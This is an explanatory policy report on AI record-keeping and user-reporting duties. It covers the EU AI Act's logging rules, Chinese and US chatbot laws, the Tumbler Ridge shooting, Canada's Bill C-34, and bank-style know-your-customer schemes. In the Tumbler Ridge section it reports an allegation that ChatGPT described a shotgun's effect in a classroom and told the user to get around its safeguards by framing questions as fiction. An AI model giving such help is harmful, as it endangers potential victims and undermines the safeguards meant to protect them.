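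Only remote biometric identification systems, such as software that searches camera footage for a wanted face, have a detailed list of what their logs must record. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result. It doesn't have to include input that led to no match, so an operator can comply without storing the face of everyone who walked past the camera. Makers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves what to record.

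Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. For hiring software, that is the software company, even if the software sends its questions to a model that OpenAI or Google runs. The employer that uses the software is the "deployer". Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The rule for providers is in Article 19 (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and the rule for deployers is in Article 26(6) (European Commission, *Article 26*).

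Who controls the logs depends largely on where the software runs. An employer that installs it on its own machines holds the logs, while one that rents it online may hold little more than the results. These articles place no duty on a company that only supplies the underlying model, so the software company could log its software's decisions and still have a zero-retention contract with the model's provider.

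A national authority can obtain the logs by sending the provider a reasoned request, under Article 21 of the Act as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, go through the authority that supervises the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, set this procedure and preserved any power those bodies already had to ask companies directly.

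The amendment also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker developed the general-purpose model they run on. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. The office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to keep all data the office considers necessary for checking compliance. The regulation sets no time limit on such an order.

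### When the duties start

The logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the amendment took effect six days before the original start date. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

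Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption is based on when the first unit went on sale, so a company could launch hiring software in November 2027 and sell it for years without a log, provided it never changed the design significantly. Few software companies go that long without updating a product, so the exemption will depend on which updates count as significant.

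Providers also use the logs for two other duties. Article 72 requires them to monitor their systems after sale, partly with data from deployers, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for this by 2 September 2027. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, which include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider has at most 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, 10 if someone has died, and two if the infringement is widespread or critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. An incident report needs to include the fault, the dates and the number of people affected, but seldom their names.

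The starting date of these two duties is less clear. The amendment postpones only the chapter on high-risk systems, and Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so formally they have applied since August 2026. But the postponed chapter contains the definition of a high-risk system, and without it the two articles have nothing to apply to. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reports too.

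### A rejected applicant

Suppose a logistics company receives 400 applications for a warehouse planner job. Hiring software gives each a score out of 100, and a recruiter interviews those who score above 70. Ana, who has a foreign diploma and spent two years out of work looking after a parent, scores 58. She suspects the software misread the diploma or marked her down for the gap.

The employer must tell Ana that it used such a system. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, she can also ask for an explanation of the decision and complain to an authority. Neither right gives her the log, but the employer could hardly give a reliable explanation without it. The table shows what the log would need to contain.

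| Entry in the log | What Ana could show with it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Her CV as the software read it | The software misread her diploma | Her education, jobs, address, probable age and career gap |
| Her score and the cut-off | The score decided the outcome | How the employer rated her |
| The main factors behind the score | The gap cost her points | Guesses about her, such as how soon she might leave |
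| The version of the model and its settings | The employer changed the criteria halfway through | Nothing about her |
| The recruiter's name, actions and times | Nobody looked at her application | How the recruiter works |
| The other applicants' scores | People with gaps did worse in general | Personal details of 399 other people |

A log of times, version numbers and error messages would be of little use to Ana, though an employer might argue that it satisfies Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that even fuller system logs are not enough when people and AI decide together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. If the recruiter never opened Ana's file, a record of the model's inputs and outputs would not show that. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP,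 an association of privacy professionals, notes that many mid-sized companies have retention policies but no proof that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with privacy. If Ana thinks the software penalizes career gaps, and that this disadvantages women, her score alone can't prove it, so somebody has to compare the scores of men and women. To find bias against people with a disability or of a particular ethnic origin, they would need to know which applicants those are. The amended Act allows companies to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A company that fixes its software in March may therefore have deleted, by May, the data that would have helped an applicant it rejected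 in February.

It is easier to cut personal data from the first row. Instead of the CV, the log could hold its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered it. The log would contain none of Ana's career history. She still has her CV, so she could supply it, an expert could confirm that the fingerprint matches, and the company could run the same version of the software on it again. This works only if the company keeps the old version and the software gives the same answer twice, which systems built on language models do not always do.

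### Six months at least, and no longer than necessary

The AI Act requires the employer to keep the log for at least six months, but the minimisation principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits storage, and the regulation gives people a right to have their data erased. That right has an exception for data that the law obliges a company to keep. If Ana, a job applicant, asks for erasure after two months, the employer can refuse to delete the log, but it would normally have to delete the copy of her CV that it was saving for future vacancies. After six months, the employer must delete the log unless it has another reason to keep it, such as a pending claim.

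The retention period also has to suit the system's purpose, and the right length varies by country. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim discrimination and three more to sue, so keeping logs for six months is enough. In France, the limit is five years, so an employer that deleted its logs after six months would destroy evidence long before the deadline to sue. That could be a reason to keep logs longer, but the employer would then hold data on every applicant for years to protect the few who sue.

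Under the clause that lets other laws provide otherwise, a national rule that capped the storage of applicants' data at three months would seem to override the six-month minimum. It is less clear whether the GDPR's general principle could, because it sets no specific time limit. A cautious company would keep the log for the full six months and reduce what it exposes by replacing names with codes, storing the key separately and giving few employees access.

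### Six months in China

China also uses a six-month minimum, but mainly to trace users. Its labelling rules for AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on much of that content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. A provider may supply an image without the visible label to a user who asks for one, if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then log who received the image and keep the log for at least six months. This would hardly affect an advertising agency, but a satirist who wanted such an image would have to leave a name or an account on record.

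The 2023 measures on generative AI services also forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping prompts and usage records that could identify a user. But a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must act against the user, keep the records and report to the authorities. China's cybersecurity law separately requires providers to keep network logs for at least six months, and its rules on synthetic media require them to verify users' real identities. Unlike Ana's log, which helps her hold a company to account, these logs help the state find the user. The ban on unlawful storage gives users limited protection because the law requires so much storage.

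### Chatbots and children in US states

American states have mostly avoided prescribing logs for chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws on chatbots that simulate a relationship or, in some states, any human conversation. All 12 require providers to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. A provider can do that only by running software over everyone's conversations, which produces the safety flags described earlier. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. To notice signs that recur over several days, the provider has to keep a record of the earlier ones, so the rule encourages lasting records of users' mental health without mentioning them.

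The state needs much less information than full logs contain. A 2025 California law, SB 243, will require providers to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without including any personal information.

Age checks create a second kind of record. Most of the 12 laws protect minors when the provider knows or has reason to know their age, but Colorado and Georgia require providers to estimate users' ages. Georgia requires this only where the risk of sexual content justifies it. New York's existing law has no special protection for minors, but a 2026 measure, S9051, addresses the subject.

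California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, is the most detailed of these laws. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI, which disputes liability. The consultant Brinsa (2026) explains in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* that from 1 July 2027 an operator must complete and document a child-safety assessment before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. The document covers the product, its foreseeable harms and the company's response to them, and need not contain any child's conversation. Testers posing as teenagers could supply much of the evidence.

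The law relies on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, which gives an age bracket instead of a date of birth. An operator that cannot get this signal must use another recognized method or apply the children's rules to everyone. Applying them to everyone requires no age data but also restricts adults. Brinsa reports that children's sessions generally end after an hour and their daily use after two, and that the chatbot's long-term memory is off by default for them.

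Some of these protections require more records, while others limit how records are used. A two-hour daily limit requires the operator to count each child's minutes, and parental controls require it to link the child's account to a parent's. Turning off memory helps by preventing the chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations, but it doesn't by itself delete the provider's copy. The law also requires reasonable measures against emotional dependence, which can build up over many exchanges that each look harmless. A company that wanted to check its product for this would learn most from real children's conversations, so it would have a defensible reason to keep them.

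### Evidence for whom

Without records, people who suspect that a system harmed them may be unable to prove it. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, applied twice to a German company in 2006 and received neither an interview nor a reason. She sued for discrimination, and in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, although a court could count the company's silence against it. A log would have given her evidence to argue over. The lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents relies heavily on his conversations with ChatGPT, which his father found on Adam's phone.

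One objection is that the accused company writes and stores the log, so it could record very little or lose the file when it would be damaging. Meister's case suggests that courts could treat a missing or empty log as evidence against the company. That would give companies a reason to keep useful logs even if no official ever looked at them.

The more serious objection is that others could ask for the log. Ana's log could show her current employer, in a later dispute, that she was looking for another job, or give an immigration office her address. The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, but this limit, like the confidentiality of American tax returns, does not cover the companies' own copies. One of the limits on official sharing is also for the company's benefit. The amendment's preamble allows officials to reuse information between the AI Act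 and the EU's law on online platforms if the company agrees, and doesn't mention the people in the records.

Defenders of the duty can reply that the employer already has Ana's CV and that the log adds only a score and some reasons. They can also point out that the duty covers particular systems for a limited time, unlike the blanket storage of telephone records that EU courts have repeatedly rejected. This reply seems good enough for hiring. It is much weaker for chatbots, because the log could contain everything a lonely teenager told the chatbot over a year, and a product assessment or a yearly count would often work instead.

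Legislators could also make the limit on use apply to the log wherever it is stored. Ana, the companies and the supervisors could use the log to examine the decision, and anyone else would need a judge's permission and a serious reason. Police would lose some evidence, but much of that evidence would not exist without the AI Act.

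## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the duty to report users

Europe's logging rules help people like Ana hold a company to account for its software, but in Canada the argument in 2026 has been about using conversation records to warn the police about users. It began with a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier because of what she wrote there, but had not told the police.

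### The account that OpenAI closed

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager who had written about gun violence over several days. The Wall Street Journal first reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees had discussed what to do. Some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided that the account did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the user and did not alert the police.

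On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that five students and an educational assistant died at the secondary school. Her mother and half-brother died at home. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, and found that she had opened a second account after the ban. Closing the first account had not kept her off the service or alerted anyone who could have visited her.

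Federal ministers called OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa. Within a week of the Journal's story, the company told them it had loosened its test for reporting users and would now consider reporting someone who might be about to commit violence even if the conversation did not mention a target, a weapon or a time. It would also consult mental health and behavioral experts on difficult cases and set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new test. This is believable but proves little, since the company wrote the test with this case in mind. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in a letter.

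In September the magazine Mother Jones published details of the conversations, which The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) summarizes. ChatGPT allegedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the user to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If that is right, OpenAI's failure went beyond not reporting the user, and a duty to report would have addressed only part of it.

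Several victims and families have sued OpenAI, and so has the province, which filed its case in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Police had already visited the home over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns from it and later returned them to their owner. An officer who received a report from OpenAI could have connected it with that history, which OpenAI's employees did not have. But the report might also have led only to one more visit.

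### An arrest in Florida

Anthropic made the opposite decision in the autumn of 2026. On 26 September a 30-year-old woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she was about to shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had bought a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) cites the arrest report, according to which Anthropic's software flagged the messages and a human team read them and reported them to the police. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident, and she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". Court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November.

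Anthropic's report is easy to defend, because the messages named a target, suggested that the attack was about to happen and mentioned a weapon, and Anthropic could not check whether the gun existed. The state's charge against the woman is harder to defend, because the crime consists of the words themselves. The charge carries up to 15 years in prison (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*).

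WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022) examined the same statute after the same sheriff's office had used it to arrest more than 50 children since 2016. The law covers written threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". All three legal experts the station consulted called it poorly written and said it lacked constitutional safeguards. Because a chatbot is not a person, a message to Claude may meet the definition only because Anthropic employs people to read flagged conversations. In that case, the company's monitoring supplied part of the offense it reported. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), American prosecutors must also show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat, which gives an obvious defense to someone who thought she was writing in a diary.

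Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article that counts the woman's case as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. In one of the others, OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI over an alleged plan to murder his former girlfriend, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). Berrien, in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, quotes a message in which he gave himself until the end of the month. OpenAI handed over two months of his conversations, which a deputy read as rehearsal and planning. A single message might have passed for rage after a breakup, so the longer record probably helped the police judge the threat, but it also gave them everything else he had typed in those two months.

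### What the companies say they will report

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect users who seem to be planning to harm others, a small team reads the conversations and may refer a case to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company said it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

Anthropic and Google each publish two relevant rules, a broad one in their privacy policies and a narrower one on their pages about government requests.

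| Company and rule | Harm that counts | How near it must be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before the shooting | Serious physical harm to others | Imminent |
| OpenAI, from February 2026 | Violence against others | Possibly imminent, even with no stated target, weapon or time |
| Anthropic, privacy policy | Serious harm to a person or to property | Not stated |
| Anthropic, government requests | Physical harm or death | Imminent |
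| Google, privacy policy | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated |
| Google, government requests | Death or serious physical harm | Not stated |

Every rule in the table allows the company to disclose but does not commit it to doing so. A user who read only Anthropic's page on government requests would expect a report in a life-threatening emergency, but the company's privacy policy, in force since 10 September, would also allow one over a plan to burn down an empty warehouse next year. OpenAI changed its rule within days. Users may never learn how a company applied its rule to them unless the police turn up.

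### How many people a classifier would flag

OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users. The other figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose 120 of these users are preparing to attack someone, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. That would be a very good result for software that has to distinguish threats from crime novels, dark jokes and song lyrics.

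The classifier would catch 108 of the 120 dangerous people. It would also flag about 120,000 people who pose no threat, because harmless people outnumber dangerous ones ten million to one, and even a tiny error rate produces many errors in a group that large. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people it flagged would be dangerous. This base-rate problem affects any search for something rare.

Human reviewers would improve the result. Suppose that they correctly dismiss 99% of the false alarms and recognize 90% of the real threats that reach them. The company could then also require another signal, such as a named victim or a recent gun purchase. Suppose that 60% of the remaining real threats and 2% of the remaining false alarms show such a signal.

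| Stage | Real threats left | Other people left | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the classifier | 108 | 120,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| After human review | 97 | 1,200 | About 1 in 13 |
| After requiring a further signal | 58 | 24 | About 7 in 10 |

If the company reported everyone left after human review, the police would hear about 1,200 harmless people a week. If it waited for the further signal, they would hear about only 24, but more than half of the 120 attackers would go unreported. OpenAI's old test resembles the last row, and its new one moves toward the row above. OpenAI says the new test would have caught Van Rootselaar's account, but the change also means reporting more people who wrote something alarming and meant nothing by it.

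Reviewing 120,000 flagged conversations a week at ten minutes each would also take 20,000 hours, the work of 500 full-time reviewers. They would read the private conversations of more than a thousand harmless people for every dangerous one, even if the company never called the police about any harmless person.

Real reviewers may do worse than the invented ones, because they read the same text that misled the software. In 2022 The New York Times reported on a father who had photographed his small son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Reviewers may also dismiss a real danger. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman whose stalker had a conversation titled "Violence list expansion".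 According to the suit, OpenAI's system shut down his account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and a human team reviewed and restored it the next day.

A duty to report that included self-harm would cover many more people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With today's number of users, that is about 1.8 million people a week, far more than any police force could visit. For many of them, a visit from armed officers would be the wrong response.

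### What Canada has proposed

Canada has not enacted a duty to report. The government responded with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which it introduced on 10 June 2026. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when defending the bill before the House of Commons heritage committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The committee was still holding hearings in early December. If Parliament passes the bill, the new regulator will take about 18 months to set up, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

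The text, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), deals with chatbots in three ways that bear on reporting:

- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or themselves, the chatbot must break off and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being on the other end.
- The regulator, a new Digital Safety Commission, must issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what to send and how.
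- Each company must submit a safety plan that describes its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and gives the number of notifications, the agencies it notified and the circumstances. The plan may not contain personal information, and the public version omits the circumstances.

The bill therefore does not require chatbot companies to call the police. The government could add that requirement later, because the bill allows regulations on how companies must handle users who express an intention to kill. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticizes the bill for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations that nobody has seen. As a result, members of Parliament are voting on a reporting system before they can read its most intrusive part.

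The guidelines would start from a low threshold, covering content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious bodily harm to another person. In Canadian law, reasonable suspicion requires only a possibility, so the bill requires only the possibility of a risk, and the danger need not be imminent. The Supreme Court of Canada applied a much stricter standard in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). It allowed a psychiatrist hired by a defense lawyer to break confidentiality because there was a clear risk to an identifiable group, the danger was death or serious injury, and it was imminent. If the Commission followed the bill's wording closely, companies would have reason to report most of the 1,200 harmless people in the example.

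The bill also states that companies need not proactively search for harmful content. But, like the American companion-chatbot laws, its crisis rule works only if software examines what every user types. The software could do this during the conversation and store nothing, which would protect privacy fairly well. However, the bill also requires companies to keep the records needed to show that they comply, and the obvious way to prove that a chatbot interrupted a dangerous conversation is to keep the conversation. The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties but not private conversations with chatbots. One reason to treat them differently is that the company's product writes half of a chatbot conversation, but people who type the same sentence to a friend and to a chatbot may not expect the difference.

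British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked Ottawa to go further and change the Criminal Code so that AI companies face clear accountability. The federal justice minister's office replied that the criminal law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, also considers a change unnecessary. He expects the bill's legal duties to make cases against the companies easier to argue.

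The province's privacy commissioner is investigating whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately, "including the potential for responses to influence behaviour", rather than whether OpenAI should have called the police. In February the office asked OpenAI for its policies and for the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened the investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the material. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

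Privacy law did not stop OpenAI from calling the police. Canada's federal privacy statute already lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then promptly tell the person in writing, which gives anyone wrongly reported a chance to object. Any new duty to report should keep this notice requirement but allow a delay when notice would endanger someone or ruin an investigation. Under Bill C-34, by contrast, social media companies that tell users what they did about flagged content must not mention a report to the police.

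### When a company's search becomes the state's

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits how far a legislature can go. It restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, so Anthropic may scan its users' conversations without a warrant, and the police may generally use what it volunteers. But if a law forces a company to search, the search may count as the government's. In 1989, the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules required railroads to carry out after accidents.

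Congress has stayed within this limit for child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of such material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police, and then preserve the material for a year. The provider has no duty to look for it. AI companies take part in this system. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement (FDLE, 2025) announced the arrest of a man after NCMEC forwarded a report about an OpenAI user.

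In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had recognized one image attached to an email as known abuse material. AOL forwarded the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then a federal appeals judge, wrote that NCMEC was a government body or acted as the government's agent, and that it had carried out a search by opening material AOL had never viewed. The court did not rule that AOL's own filtering was a government search. Ackerman's conviction survived because a later ruling accepted that NCMEC had acted in good faith. In 2021, another appeals court ruled against investigators who had opened images without a warrant after Google's software matched them but no employee had looked at them.

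Under these rulings, a law requiring AI companies to report threats they already know about would probably be safe. If the law required them to scan every conversation for threats, users could argue that the government was searching more than a billion people without a warrant. Dangerous users would gain the most from that argument, because they could ask a court to exclude the evidence.

Government pressure short of a law is harder to classify. The Florida Attorney General's Office, for example, has opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI is responsible for ChatGPT's role in a shooting at Florida State University. A company that scans more because it fears prosecution still chooses to scan, and courts usually accept that providers have their own business reasons for scanning. But a defendant's claim that the company was working for the government becomes stronger as officials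 push more openly for monitoring.

Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant to read a user's messages. Anthropic's staff had read the Florida messages before the sheriff's office did, so the deputies probably did not conduct a new search by reading the same text. If software had forwarded the conversation without human review, they might have needed a warrant to open it.

### Whether a duty would help

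The families' case does not depend on catching all 120 attackers, because OpenAI's software had already found the account and its staff had judged the messages serious enough for a ban. A reporting duty that applied only at that point would require no new monitoring, and it would take the decision away from executives who have commercial reasons to avoid a reputation for informing on customers. Similarly, since the *Tarasoff* case in California in 1976, many American states have required or allowed therapists to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

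Supporters of a duty to report can also point out that the company judged the risk in secret when it banned the account. A user the company considers dangerous enough to ban but not to report can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did.

Opponents mainly worry about what companies would do to avoid punishment. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, an opinion piece carried by a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will lead companies to monitor more and disclose more to the police. The argument is weaker against the current text, which makes reporting only a guideline, than against a binding duty. A company could lose billions for missing an attacker but almost nothing for prompting a needless police visit. Child-abuse reporting already has this problem. NCMEC received more than 36 million reports in 2023, and Stanford researchers found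 the following year that police struggled to tell which pointed to a child in danger. A duty that applies only to what companies know also gives them a reason to review fewer flags.

A duty to report could also deter people from seeking help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because it seems safer than telling a doctor. There is some evidence from therapy that this matters. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they imposed a mandatory duty to warn on therapists, and estimated in 2014 that it raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided them. This is a single study of laws that differ in many details, and chatbots differ from therapists, but it is a reason to doubt that more reporting always means fewer deaths.

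Other people want companies to send worrying conversations to independent experts instead of directly to the police. Companies don't know whether a user owns a gun or has a history of violence. The police do, but they have little training in telling a fantasy from a plan. A panel of threat-assessment specialists could review conversations without users' names, dismiss most cases, and ask for a user's identity only when the text seemed to justify it. It could also send a nurse or a crisis worker instead of an officer. The woman in Florida might have needed that kind of help, although a message about a new gun would probably have gone to the police under any system.

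Such a panel would need its own safeguards. If the state created and funded it, it might count as part of the state, as NCMEC did in *Ackerman*, so it should read only what the company's staff had already read and get a judge's approval for anything more. It would also hold a new set of records of people's worst moments, so the law would have to require it to delete the cases it dismissed, which in the invented example would cover more than 1,000 people a week.

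## Identity checks and suspicious-use reports on the model of banking

American banks have reported suspicious customers to the government for decades under the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1970 and has extended several times since. A duty to report dangerous users would be new for AI companies, but several proposals for AI borrow from the banking system, so it matters how well that system works.

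### What a bank has to do

Before an American bank opens an account for a baker, it carries out a know-your-customer (KYC) check, taking her name, date of birth, address and taxpayer number and verifying them, usually against an identity document. Software then monitors the account for activity that doesn't fit her business. Suppose she deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday, Wednesday and Friday of one week. Banks must report anyone who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, however innocent the reason. Each of her deposits is just under that limit, which looks like an attempt to avoid the report, and splitting deposits for that purpose is a crime.

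An employee now looks at the account. If the transactions seem suspicious and total $5,000 or more, the bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, normally within 30 days. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and forbids the bank to tell the baker about it. She may sell at a market three days a week and always take in about that much, but nobody will ask her.

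In the year to September 2025, banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million cash reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Staff at 464 agencies can search these reports with FinCEN's tool, and some federal agencies search them from their own systems. Together they ran 63.9 million searches that year. No judge has to approve a search, largely because of the third-party doctrine.

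### What the reports are worth

Investigators value the reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal agencies, and its *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimates that more than 72% of them used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The IRS also leads or takes part in teams that meet regularly to sort through new reports in 94 federal court districts. These teams seized $385.4 million in assets over three years.

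Investigators seem to use the reports more for looking up suspects than for finding new cases. In 88.6% of the criminal cases that the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject already had at least one report on file, while only 11.7% of its investigations began with a report. FinCEN's figures for five FBI programs that year add up to about 20,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) that named the programs' subjects, or 0.4% of all SARs filed. Other agencies use SARs too, so the share that helps someone must be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports were useful, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones to keep sending.

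The data on cash reports are better. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement used FinCEN's portal to look at about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023. One reason is that the $10,000 limit dates from 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, which would have removed at least 90% of the reports. These are routine filings, so the figure doesn't show how often anyone reads a SAR. A fixed legal threshold in tokens would go out of date much sooner than the cash limit did, because AI use is growing so quickly.

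If suspicious-use reports are useful mainly for looking people up, a narrower tool might provide most of that benefit. Investigators who reasonably suspect a named person of terrorism or money laundering can have FinCEN ask financial institutions whether that person has an account. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and received 64,259 positive answers. A similar system for AI would let the police find a suspect's accounts without requiring providers to report every user who seemed odd.

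### Costs, defensive filing and dropped customers

GAO estimated that the direct cost of compliance at 11 banks in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. This was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks but less than 1% at each of the three largest. Checking identities and filing reports were the most expensive duties, averaging 29% and 28% of the total. The sample was too small to represent all banks, but a similar pattern in AI would favor the largest providers.

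Banks also file reports to protect themselves. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, most of it on TD Bank, for failures of monitoring and reporting, but a bank risks very little by filing a needless SAR. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce the paperwork. Their guidance, also published by the credit-union regulator NCUA (2025), says banks don't have to keep reporting continuing activity on a fixed schedule. It also says they don't have to document a decision not to file, which PYMNTS described as an end to a culture of "defensive documentation". The latest SAR figures cover the period before the guidance, so they don't measure its effect.

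Some banks drop customers who are expensive to check. U.S. Treasury (2023) calls this de-risking and defines it as cutting off broad categories of customers instead of assessing each one's risk. The groups it affects most include smaller money-transfer businesses, according to Orrick's *Treasury announces strategy to address financial institution de-risking* (2023), and charities that work abroad. ICBA's *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023) reports that the cost of compliance is a key factor and that the practice pushes money out of the regulated system. The people the rules are meant to monitor may therefore end up outside any monitoring.

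The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that most of the 28.7 million reports a year are filed because someone used a lot of cash, not because anyone suspected a crime.

### From bank accounts to computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the best-known version of this model for AI. Cloud companies that rent out AI chips would verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing, keep records, and report customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The government could then order a company to deny a customer access.

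The threshold would be a total number of computing operations, which a cloud company can calculate from its bills. If a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, that is 720,000 chip-hours, or about 2.6 billion chip-seconds. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the customer could run at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The cloud company never has to look at the customer's data or code, so Egan and Heim argue that the scheme requires no trade-off with privacy. That is a fair claim for their scheme, which covers companies that train advanced models but not the everyday use of finished models.

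Heim and other colleagues later proposed a wider role for cloud companies, which would also secure their customers' models and verify what those customers report. Ansari thinks the argument also applies to the use of models, but that the practical work is very different. A company training a large model is one identifiable customer with a contract that runs for weeks, while a provider serving a finished model receives huge numbers of small requests, many generated by other programs. Monitoring each request also intrudes on people in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't.

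In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a much stronger use of the same identity checks. They include know-your-customer (KYC) checks on buyers of computing power in a system for halting large training runs worldwide.

### What American law requires so far

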